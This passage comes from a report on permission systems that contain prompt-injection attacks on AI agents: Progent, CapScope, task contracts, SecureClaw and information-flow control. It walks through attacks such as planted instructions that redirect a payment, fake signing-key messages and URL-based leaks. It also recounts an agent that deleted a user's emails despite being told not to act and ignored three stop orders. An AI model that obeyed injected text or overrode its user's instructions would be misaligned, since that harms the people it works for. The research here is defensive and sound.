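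To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either a BigQuery scope that allows 286 methods or a read-only scope for Google's whole cloud platform that allows 565. By Xu's count, 144 of the BigQuery scope's methods change something, compared with 61 of the read-only scope's. Under MiniScope's cost rule, the agent would get the BigQuery scope, though someone more worried about damage than about privacy might choose the read-only one.

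Language models don't reliably choose the least risky set of permissions. Xu gave six models a choice between minimal and larger sets, and they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission, which gives that person more to read.

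The ambiguity Xu found comes from having to choose from a vendor's list of scopes, so a harness can also avoid it by writing its own predicates. If two capabilities with the same effect type both cover a task, a capability that requires both predicates to be true also covers it and is no broader than either. However, the agent's token would still carry one of the vendor's scopes, so the extra precision would depend on every call passing through the harness.

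### Progent: rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets permissions on the individual arguments of a tool call. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, which can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. For the bookkeeper, one rule would allow the transfer tool if the account is the supplier's and the amount is at most 1,840. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it sends the model a message explaining the refusal so that the agent can continue with the task.

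A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). This extends the relation between two capabilities to whole sets of rules. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether *P*′ allows any call that *P* does not. If there is no such call, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change is an expansion and requires approval.

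Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains attacks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, and automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. When they left the first policy unchanged, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything an attacker could alter.

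AgentDojo also allows a comparison between restricting tools and restricting their arguments. One of its existing defences uses a model to decide which tools a task needs, then removes the rest. Agents using this defence resisted fewer attacks and completed fewer tasks than those using Progent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the defence ignoring arguments, so that it either removes a tool the agent needs or leaves it available for any purpose. Progent could also revise its rules during a task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting arguments.

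On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes to Progent's policies were expansions, so asking a person to approve just the first policy and each expansion would take fewer approvals than asking about every call. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed these carefully, but a hurried user could do much worse. Like other permissions, Progent's rules can't stop an attack that stays within what the task requires.

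### A tool's name and its consequence

Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Any system of capabilities has this weakness, because the harness must know eff(*t*), the effect of each tool, before it can check anything. Names can mislead even without an attacker, and MiniScope's language-model baselines did badly on Outlook partly because the name Mail.Read wrongly suggests that the scope is part of Mail.ReadWrite.

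Developers could declare their tools' effects themselves. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), developers label each tool according to whether it only computes, reads, writes or makes an irreversible change. They also list the resources it touches, as patterns over its arguments. For a tool that updates a calendar event, for instance, they declare that it reads and writes the event with the given number. A further label records whether calling the tool twice has the same result as calling it once, which matters for payments. These declarations help only if they are honest and complete, and no central authority checks the tools that developers offer through MCP.

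The alternative is to infer the effect from the tool's description. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a mapper, a language model that read each tool's name, description and list of inputs and assigned one or more action labels such as "delete," "send" or "spend." A user could then set one rule for, say, all deletions. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, and three people independently labeled 120 of them, including many ambiguous or high-stakes ones.

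Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the instructions and tested the mapper on the other 100. The mapper's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of those 100 tools, and its main action matched for 90.0%. Across all 120 tools, the full set matched for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching and 16.7% for first sorting tools into broad read, write or administrator scopes. The 72.5% overstates the mapper's accuracy on new tools because it includes the 20 used for tuning.

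Yan then simulated rules that forbade each category of action. The mapper failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%, and it could not catch errors the mapper made with high confidence. When Yan ran the mapper ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels from one run to another, while the labels for ten clear cases never changed.

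A real deployment might contain easier tools, which would improve these results, or deceptive descriptions, which Yan did not test. The human labels also came from the descriptions alone, so if a description leaves out something the tool does, the mapper and the people can agree and both be wrong. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself, and the accompanying user study used labels that a researcher had checked.

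### One tool, many effects

Even a perfect label for every tool cannot separate a tool's harmless uses from its dangerous ones. A shell, or command line, takes a command as its only argument, and that command can list a folder, delete it or send its contents to a stranger. Yan's mapper labels a tool when the agent first discovers it and does not receive the arguments of a particular call, so every shell command gets the same label, and a label broad enough to stop the dangerous commands would also stop the harmless ones.

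The same difficulty appears when software analyses code before running it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes tracing which effects each part of an agent add-on can cause. If the code reaches a function that runs arbitrary text as a program, the analysis assumes the code can cause every possible effect. This is safe, but it gives all such add-ons the same result.

For a shell, eff(*t*) is "execute," so any finer restriction must come from the predicate *φ*. Bouras and colleagues split a compound command into its parts and check each one, so permission to run pytest, a program that tests Python code, doesn't extend to a second command attached to it. But pytest itself loads and runs code from the project, some of which an attacker may have written. The harness can check the command but not the effects of running it, so Bouras and colleagues still require a sandbox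 around the process.

A bank transfer is easier to control because its account and amount are separate arguments. But its effect can also depend on something outside the call. Suppose the bookkeeper's capability identified the payee as "the supplier" instead of by account number, and the agent could edit saved payees. The tampered invoice could lead the agent to replace the supplier's saved account with the thief's and then make a transfer that passed every check.

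## Task contracts: fixing the limits before work begins

A capability limits one kind of effect, but someone still has to decide which capabilities a task gets. A task contract fixes that set once, from trusted input, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits have to be set before then because a document may contain an attacker's text, and they have to be enforced outside the model because a model can lose an instruction or fail to follow it.

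### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through one of her email inboxes and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. She told it "don't action until I tell you to," but it deleted and archived hundreds of messages anyway. Screenshots reproduced in Willison (2026) show that she ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept clearing old mail. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

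In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the researcher said the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said, was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The summary left out her instruction.

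When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is poor evidence that the instruction had survived, because her question repeated it. The agent also wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to get approval in future. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the contents of this file survive compaction. But the rule is still only text for the model to read, and the delete tool still works without approval. Readers also told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded command, a plain "stop," which presumably works however the model interprets the conversation.

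Yue's diagnosis is one person's account of one incident, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete mail, along with almost the same instruction. When the transcript passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user told the agent to continue without authorizing any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

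In a second version, the user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. Better summaries would therefore have prevented many of the deletions but not all, because the model sometimes broke a rule it had just read.

Other measurements suggest that compaction is especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore lose its limits and still be competent at its task.

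Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, including a ban on purchases above $100. No model broke a rule that was fully visible in its context. After one compaction, with no attacker, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials, and violations of the spending limit rose by 43 percentage points. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which lose more information. Rules did not weaken when they were in the system message, a block of developer instructions that the harness preserved. Reinserting a rule after each compaction brought violations back to zero.

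Careful handling of text can help a great deal. But Chen's result of zero and the 13 deletions that Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed come from different models and tasks, and a user can't know in advance which result to expect. If the harness holds the $100 limit and checks each purchase against it, enforcing the limit no longer depends on the model retaining it.

### What a document may supply

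If a model drafted the bookkeeper's contract after reading the tampered invoice, it might copy the thief's account into the contract as the permitted payee, and the harness would then allow a payment to that account. The contract must therefore come from sources the attacker could not have written, such as the bookkeeper's request and the list of saved payees.

Even the user's request can contain untrusted text. If the bookkeeper forwards the supplier's email with the words "please deal with this," everything below those words came from outside. If the harness trusts the whole message, an attacker can use the email to influence the contract's terms.

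Some values are also unknown until the agent opens a document. *TraceGrant* (2026) lets outside data supply information, but only the user's request can grant authority. It distinguishes authority-bearing arguments, which determine what an action affects and how much, from payload arguments, such as the wording of a note. In a bank transfer, the account and the amount are authority-bearing.

*APEX* (2026) works through a similar case. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces an increase of EUR 100, and an attacker has added an instruction to change the recipient's account. The contract lets the file supply one number, the increase. Ordinary code adds it to the existing rent and checks that the sum matches the EUR 1,200 the agent proposes to pay. The file cannot change the recipient, so the harness refuses when the agent proposes the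 attacker's account. The agent can still complete the legitimate update. An attacker who altered the increase itself would be more likely to succeed, unless the contract also capped that figure.

### CapScope, step by step

The capabilities that Bouras and colleagues define are part of CapScope, a system they built for coding agents. CapScope begins with a preflight, a separate model call made before the agent starts work. This call receives the user's request and the project's file tree, which lists file and folder names but not file contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need.

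The prediction takes effect only after ordinary code in the harness validates it and compiles it into a set of capabilities, *D*, which limits the agent's permissions for the whole task. The harness freezes *D* before the agent opens a file or runs a command, and discards it when the session ends. The preflight can still predict too much or too little, but nothing the agent reads later can change *D*.

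The main agent, called the orchestrator, then delegates parts of the job to sub-agents. For each one it names a role, a subtask and a set of requested capabilities *C*′. The harness adds certain permissions that the role needs and the orchestrator forgot to request, then installs only those that fit under the ceiling:

*C*″ = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}.

As before, *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that *c*′ is no broader than *c*. The harness drops any request that fails this test. The orchestrator's own calls have separate permissions, which may be narrower, so an orchestrator that can only read may still give a sub-agent permission to write if the ceiling includes it.

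From then on, the harness checks every call against the permissions of the agent that made it. In one of Bouras and colleagues' examples, a developer asks for a fix to a program's failing login tests. One sub-agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking message saying that the signing key has changed and that the build needs the new key, which it includes. Anyone who knows that key could forge login tokens. The runner reads the message and tries to write the key into the program, but the harness blocks the call because the runner has permission only to read and run tests.

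A list of forbidden actions would probably not catch this, since the key belongs in an ordinary source file and the edit looks like normal maintenance. A single policy for the whole task would not catch it either, because the patcher must be able to write source files and the runner would have the same permission.

### How much the ceiling stopped

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed a malicious instruction in one of five locations: the project's README, an automatically loaded instruction file called AGENTS.md, an add-on file, a source comment or the test output. Each instruction asked for something that might be reasonable in another maintenance job, such as running one of the project's utilities. They ran every combination of project and location three times under each of four permission systems, for a total of 300 runs, or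 75 per system.

| Permission system | Injected action ran | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One task-specific policy for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The third row shows a task contract whose permissions are shared by all the sub-agents. Although it was tailored to the job before the agent saw any malicious text, the injected action still ran in 44% of runs. Most of CapScope's advantage therefore came from dividing the permissions among the sub-agents. This result partly reflects the choice of attacks, which stayed close to normal work. A shared policy would presumably have done better against an instruction to upload the project to a stranger's server.

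All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A sub-agent may receive more permission than its subtask needs, such as write access to a folder instead of one file. Or the malicious text may influence how the orchestrator describes the subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. In both cases the action is within the permission ceiling, so the harness correctly allows it.

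Of the seven repairs that CapScope failed to complete, two failed because the preflight had left out permission to edit the source code. In two more, the runner worked out the correct edit, but it never reached the patcher. The other three ended with passing tests but ran out of time. CapScope's runs took more than twice as long on average as unrestricted ones, but five runs that hit the 900-second limit raised the mean, and the median was only 208 seconds. Some of the delay came from repeated attempts at the injected action, which the model tried in 34 runs and more than once in 27 of them. A user watching the session could have ended those attempts after the first refusal, but the test involved no people.

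These are small repairs by one model, and a large job would give the preflight more chances to leave something out. The ceiling also limits only calls made through the harness. It does not limit the project code that the tests run, so a sandbox is still needed. Search commands such as grep can also look at files outside the folders an agent may read. The preflight itself is slightly exposed to attack because a file's name can contain an instruction, which Bouras and colleagues did not test.

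### Replaying the same request

Part of the drop from 47 to 3 under CapScope came from the model attempting the injected action less often, not from CapScope blocking it. With ambient authority, the action ran in 47 runs, so the model must have attempted it in about that many or more. Under CapScope, the model attempted it in only 34, whether by chance or because the divided permissions led it to act differently.

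Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the two. Let *I* be the set of requests a task permits, and let *q* be the model's request. The model is compromised if

*q* ∉ *I*.

Harm occurs under a permission system only if the agent attempts an action the user didn't intend and the service executes it. If an assistant is asked to summarize a report and tries to delete it instead, the assistant has already made a mistake, but the report still exists until the service deletes it. A permission system can prevent the deletion without making the model any harder to mislead.

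In Hagverdiyev's paired replay method, the model reads the task and the malicious content, then makes one request. The test software saves that request with its arguments and submits it unchanged to each permission system, restoring the files, calendar, mailbox or accounts to the same state each time. Because every system receives the same request in the same state, any difference in outcome comes from the permissions. In separate runs, the model might send a deletion to one system and a harmless read to another, and the second would look safer even if its permissions were no stricter.

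The test covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with five small, locally run models. After reading malicious content, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad credential, the service executed 1,649 of them. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, so they should not be counted as requests that restricted permissions stopped. With each of three credentials restricted to the task's permitted actions and resources, the service executed none of the out-of-task requests and refused none that the task allowed.

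Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result of a correctly enforced limit. The restricted credentials did not reduce the number of bad requests. After a refusal, the models did something safe in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but the main experiment did not measure whether they finished the user's task.

The permissions also checked only the action and the resource, so they could not catch a permitted action with a harmful argument. They did not track how many times an action was performed either, and in an early trial the service made the same legitimate payment twice.

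Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand, knowing what the task was. The experiment is good evidence that a harness or service can enforce a correct contract, but it does not show whether anyone can produce correct contracts for thousands of ordinary tasks.

### Predicting permissions from the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a way to limit an agent's permissions to those its task needs. In many companies, an agent keeps every permission that a department might ever need. Noyan's system instead grants a permission only if it passes three filters. The first is a fixed maximum set of permissions for the department. The second is a small language model that predicts the required permissions from the task description. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making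 web requests in the same task, which could leak data.

The data consisted of 600 invented tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task had a label showing which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. To measure exposure, he gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. The weights total 31, and a method's score is the share of that total it removes.

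The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of permissions. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, and the rules against combinations removed no more. The gap between the two figures is a reasonable estimate of how much access an agent holds only because its department sometimes needs it. But the score also counts the removal of permissions that the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

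At its standard setting, the classifier granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of the test tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that Noyan gave six examples, granted too much on 42% of tasks and too little on 11%.

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for company use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and at least 90% of the system's grants had to be correct, averaged across permissions. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. Stricter settings made the grants more accurate but denied needed permissions on more tasks.

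When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules against combinations did cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but they also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the department held both, so the rule took one away. Noyan suggests checking combinations while the agent works, when it is clear which permissions it uses.

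Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. For example, permission to read a database covers both harmless and confidential records, and this permission accounted for 34% of the excess risk at his recommended setting. Likewise, permission to make bank transfers would not limit whom the bookkeeper could pay. All 600 tasks were also benign, and he expects the classifier to grant too much if an attacker can influence the description it reads.

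### The bookkeeper's contract

In the running illustration, the harness could start with this contract:

| Limit | Where it comes from | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Read only this supplier's messages and the March invoice | The request and the saved contacts | False statements in the invoice |
| Make one transfer of at most EUR 2,000, to the supplier's account as saved when the task began | The request, a margin the bookkeeper chose and the list of payees | A wrong amount up to the limit |
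| Send one email, to the supplier's saved address | The request and the saved contacts | Wrong or misleading wording |
| Expire at midnight | The bookkeeper's usual setting | Anything the other limits allow before then |

The agent reads the invoice and proposes to pay EUR 1,840 to the account below the total. The harness compares that account with the one in the contract and refuses the payment. If the agent then tries to change the saved payee, the harness refuses again, because the contract doesn't permit editing payees. Even if somebody else changed the saved payee during the task, the contract would still contain the old account number. The thief therefore receives no money, even if the model accepted the whole invoice as genuine.

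Now suppose the agent misreads the total and proposes paying EUR 1,990 to the supplier's real account. The harness makes the payment because the payee is right, the amount is below EUR 2,000 and no transfer has been made yet. The supplier receives EUR 150 too much. A false total on the invoice could have the same result.

The contract still limits the damage. The agent can overpay by at most EUR 160, and only to a supplier the bookkeeper knows. A limit of EUR 1,840 would have stopped this error, but it would also have blocked a legitimate payment that included a EUR 25 late fee. Only an exact-effect approval ties consent to the exact amount, and the contract can set the outer limits for that approval.

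Dividing the work among sub-agents would add less here than it did for CapScope. The bookkeeper could let one sub-agent read the mail and another make the payment, but the account is already fixed, so even a single agent doing both jobs couldn't send the money to the thief. CapScope's patcher has broad permission to write because a programmer rarely knows the exact edit in advance, so it's important that no other sub-agent has the same permission.

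Existing software can implement most of such a contract. OpenFGA, an open-source permissions system, describes a design in which every task starts with no permissions and receives only those it needs. A permission can expire after a set time or a set number of calls, and the system can check that the agent making a call belongs to the task. A sub-agent either shares the task's permissions or receives a new task with fewer. The application deletes all of the task's permissions when the work is done.

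The software that requests a decision from OpenFGA must supply the current number of calls. It is safest for the harness to increase that number when it sends a payment. If it waits for the bank's confirmation and the connection fails, the agent may try again and pay twice.

### Too tight, too loose and who may change it

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about defaults also applies to contracts. Users soon notice a contract that is too tight, as in two of CapScope's failed repairs, but may never notice one that is too loose. *Agenra* (2026), which proposes a language for writing agent permissions, notes that the monitor that checks calls cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If the bookkeeper's contract allowed payment to any saved payee, the harness would not block a payment to the wrong supplier.

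Task contracts are hard to draft partly because requests leave out details. "Pay the supplier", for example, doesn't specify which supplier, which invoice or how much. Hagverdiyev reports that PAuth, a system that derives permissions from a task's wording, authorized 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user anything, and all 100 after its developers refined the wording. No drafting method can safely fill in missing details from an untrusted document, so the user has to be specific at the start or answer a question later.

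When a contract is too tight, the agent can ask for a change but must not be able to make one. *Agenra* lets an agent request actions but not alter the policy or issue approvals. CapScope optionally lets the user approve one additional capability outside the conversation with the model, and the harness records it as a new grant. Narrowing a contract needs less caution, because the worst result is a task that stops.

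A message saying that someone approved a change is no substitute for the approval itself. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) gives the example of a reimbursement agent that receives the claim "the expense is approved." Another agent can pass on that claim without having any power to approve expenses, and relaying it through more agents adds no authority. The software that changes the ledger must check for a valid approval from someone entitled to give it. Even then, the expense may not be genuine, because a valid signature shows only that this person approved it.

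An amendment is also riskier than the original contract because it comes after the agent has read untrusted text. In the illustration, the agent might report that the supplier has changed banks and ask permission to pay the new account. If the bookkeeper agrees, the amended contract will allow the harness to send the money to the thief. Preventing the theft now depends on the bookkeeper, but the agent is repeating the thief's false claim as fact. The bookkeeper therefore needs to check the account without relying on the agent, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

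Frequent amendments also bring back the prompts that the contract was meant to replace. Suppose that a task would otherwise lead to *k* prompts, and that with a contract the user confirms the limits once and then approves *m* amendments. The contract reduces the number of prompts only if

1 + *m* < *k*.

A coding job with 40 commands would need 6 prompts instead of 40 even if the contract were amended five times, with one prompt for the first confirmation and one for each amendment. The bookkeeper's task has only two consequential effects, the transfer and the email. If the harness would otherwise have asked only about those two, a contract with one amendment saves no prompts. The harness can skip the first confirmation, as CapScope does, but then no person checks whether the limits match what the user meant.

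At the rate Noyan's classifier withheld permissions, about 21 of every 100 tasks would need at least one amendment. Users who get such requests every day may start approving them by reflex. A careless amendment can do more damage than a careless approval of a single call, because the added permission may cover every later call of the same kind until the task ends. OpenFGA's guide also shows how to implement "always allow," which gives the agent the permission for all its future tasks. An amendment that expires after one call avoids this buildup of permissions but doesn't reduce the number of requests. If the bookkeeper has to approve a late fee every month, the better remedy is to raise the limit in the next contract.

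## Bounded reads: letting an agent look without asking

Before the bookkeeper's agent can pay the invoice, it has to find and open the invoice and look at the messages around it. A harness can run these calls without asking the user if the task contract sets limits in advance on their source, amount and returned content. Calls limited this way are bounded reads, and the user accepts all the limits at once by confirming the contract.

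### How much of the work is reading

*IdeaTrail* (2026) collects recorded runs in which agents developed scientific ideas. Opening documents made up 51.2% of their tool calls, searching or fetching web pages 36.5%, and writing and editing only 9.5%.

Other tasks have a different mix of calls, and the mix changes during a run. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that in several coding and data-analysis setups, reads were about 60–80% of calls in the first quarter of a run and close to zero in the last quarter. It counted every shell command as executing or writing, even commands that only print a file, so it probably undercounts reads.

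Agents may still read far more often than they change anything, even though more of the tools downloaded for them can make changes. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked downloads of tools built for MCP and found that the share belonging to tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't measure how often an agent calls a tool, though. An agent with a single payment tool could read fifty documents for every payment it makes.

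Asking about every read would also discourage calls that prevent mistakes. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for the cause of 30 failed tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. In 11 of them, the agent had changed something without first gathering the information it needed. The researchers then added a second agent that makes further read-only calls before each write and rejects the write if the evidence contradicts it. With GPT-5-mini, completion of the harder tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. Some of that gain came from information the first agent had already seen and overlooked, but under per-call approval every additional read would have required another prompt.

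Jiang and colleagues distinguished reads from writes using the request types that AppWorld's interface already publishes. POST, PUT and DELETE requests count as writes, so no model has to judge them. A harness could use the same test to decide which calls need a permission prompt, but it would treat every read as harmless.

### What a read can expose and bring in

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. By reading the mail, the agent takes in both the attacker's instruction and the private text the attacker wants. Nothing has leaked yet, but the agent's next outgoing message could contain that text.

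Some reads also send information out. Costa and colleagues note that a search of the public web can have effects that outsiders observe, such as a change in a site's visitor statistics. A web address can also contain data. If an injected instruction makes the agent open a page on the thief's site whose address includes the bookkeeper's account number, the thief has the number as soon as the request arrives. Judged by its request type, this would still count as a read. A harness should therefore treat a request to an arbitrary web address as a send.

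### Five bounds

For the bookkeeper's task, the read permissions in the contract might look like this.

| Bound | In the illustration | Risk it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mail from the supplier's saved address, and the March invoice | Exposure of other people's mail, and instructions planted by strangers | A tampered document from the permitted source |
| Time range | Mail received since 1 March | Exposure of old correspondence | Anything the attacker sent recently |
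| Number of items | 20 messages in the whole task | Bulk copying of the mailbox | A secret that fits in one message |
| Fields returned | Sender, date, subject, amount due | Exposure of unrelated details, and room for injected text | A false amount |
| Where the result may go | The agent's workspace and the note to the supplier | Leaks to anyone else | Leaks to the supplier |

The harness can check the first three bounds before it runs the call. Suppose the agent has already received *n* messages and asks for *m* more. With *S* as the permitted senders, *t*₀ as the earliest date and *N* as the cap, the harness allows the read only if

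sender ∈ *S*, date received ≥ *t*₀ and *n* + *m* ≤ *N*.

Without the running total *n*, an agent with a cap of 20 messages per call could read the whole mailbox in batches of 20. The sender and date also have to come from a source the attacker can't forge. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses and that outsiders cannot alter some system-generated timestamps.

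The harness applies the fourth bound by removing the other fields from the tool's response before the model receives it. The fifth is the hardest to enforce because it restricts later calls. Once the model has read a message, it can paraphrase, translate or split up the contents, and a search of outgoing mail for the original words would miss the rewritten contents. Researchers have tried to get around this either by keeping the sensitive values away from the model or by tracking everything the model might have derived from them.

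### SecureClaw: planning without the values

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) puts a trusted gateway between the agent and its data. When a tool returns something sensitive, the gateway stores the original and gives the model a short summary and an opaque handle, an unpredictable reference number. In the paper's example, the agent reads an invoice and receives the handle INV_42 and the text "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday." The agent can mention INV_42 in its plan, save it in memory or pass it to another agent, but cannot use it to retrieve the invoice.

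Each handle has a record of who may use it, in which session, until when, for which version of the document and for which destinations. When the model proposes an outgoing action, a separate program checks the exact request before fetching the original and carrying out the action.

Fixed rules produce the core of the summary without a language model. They keep at most eight fields or list items per group and cut each text field at 512 characters. They also replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with temporary tokens, and delete certain suspicious markers and tags. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker can't write text that makes the summarizer reveal more, as might happen with a model.

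Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw and several other defences with the same older model, GPT-4o mini. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). Another benchmark, AgentLeak, tests whether private data ends up in the final answer, in messages between agents or in their shared memory. Of the other defences, DRIFT adds rules and isolates injected text inside the agent's own software, while Faramesh checks actions before they run but lets the model see the raw data.

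| Result | No defence | DRIFT | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 2.4% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 47.2% | 52.8% | 47.7% | 56.6% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed with no attack | 70.1% | 59.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| AgentLeak: attacked scenarios with a leak | 94.0% | 72.2% | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| ASB: attacks that succeeded | 91.7% | 87.8% | 0% | 0% |
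| ASB: tasks completed under attack | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 88.9% |

Faramesh stopped every attack on ASB but prevented no leaks on AgentLeak, so checking actions does little for data the model has already read. A small ablation on 24 attacked AgentLeak tasks also suggests this. The full system leaked nothing in messages between agents, even when the checks on outgoing actions were removed, but removing only the handles led to leaks in those messages in 5 tasks.

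The 88.9% on ASB looks better than it should because the undefended agent completed almost nothing under attack. AgentDojo without attacks gives a fairer idea of how much the defense reduces task completion. The agent completed 60.8% of tasks with the defense and 70.1% without it. Even the 60.8% depended partly on a step that converts tokens back into the real values for tools and for the benchmark's scorer. When Ma and Schmid turned that step off in a separate set of runs, completion without attacks fell from 56.7% to 46.4%.

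All four successful AgentDojo attacks stayed within what the policy allowed, and in three of them the attacker had chosen the recipient. The tampered invoice could succeed the same way. The gateway would replace the thief's account number with a token, the model would copy the token into the transfer, and trusted software would turn it back into the thief's number. The contract still has to specify the payee, because hiding an account number doesn't ensure that it's the right one.

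### What the summary still reveals

Ma and Schmid measured what their summaries reveal by preparing 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret. The two summaries differed in 35 pairs, so a model could have told those secrets apart. The rules reliably hid account numbers and email addresses, but they didn't hide names written as plain text, subject lines or anything in the first 512 characters of a message.

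Those 512 characters are also enough to hold an instruction. The rules delete known markers, but a claim that the supplier has changed banks reads like ordinary business writing, so it would presumably reach the model with only the account number replaced. A shorter summary leaves less room for such a claim, but also less room for the information the agent needs.

The gateway also has to identify sensitive fields correctly. Ma and Schmid made it miss some at random. When it missed 1% of them, a protected value leaked in 3.6% of attacked scenarios, and when it missed 20%, one leaked in 17.1%. Marking up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive caused no leaks and barely affected how many tasks the agent completed, so hiding a field is the better choice when its sensitivity is unclear.

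Even a good classifier can miss a protected field when a task involves many fields. One that Ma and Schmid tested found 99.2% of the protected fields, but it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. A simpler method that conservatively marked fields based on the database's structure leaked no protected values in the same 996 tasks, and the agent completed 85.9% of them.

### Tracking where data came from

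The second approach attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, records who may read each item and whether it came from a trusted source. If *A* is the set of people who may read one document and *B* the set who may read another, then only the people in *A* ∩ *B* may read a text derived from both. The harness lets the agent send that text to a group of recipients *R* only if

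*R* ⊆ *A* ∩ *B*.

This would catch the payment note with another client's records pasted in, which a permission that checks only the recipient would allow. The bookkeeper and the supplier may read the supplier's mail, and the bookkeeper and the other client may read the records. Only the bookkeeper may read a note that combines the two, so the harness refuses to send it to the supplier, even though the address is correct.

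Trust works similarly. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and FIDES blocks a consequential action if untrusted data influenced the choice to take it. Applied strictly, this rule stops a lot of ordinary work, because everything the model produces after the agent reads one outside email counts as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added these checks to a basic agent using GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

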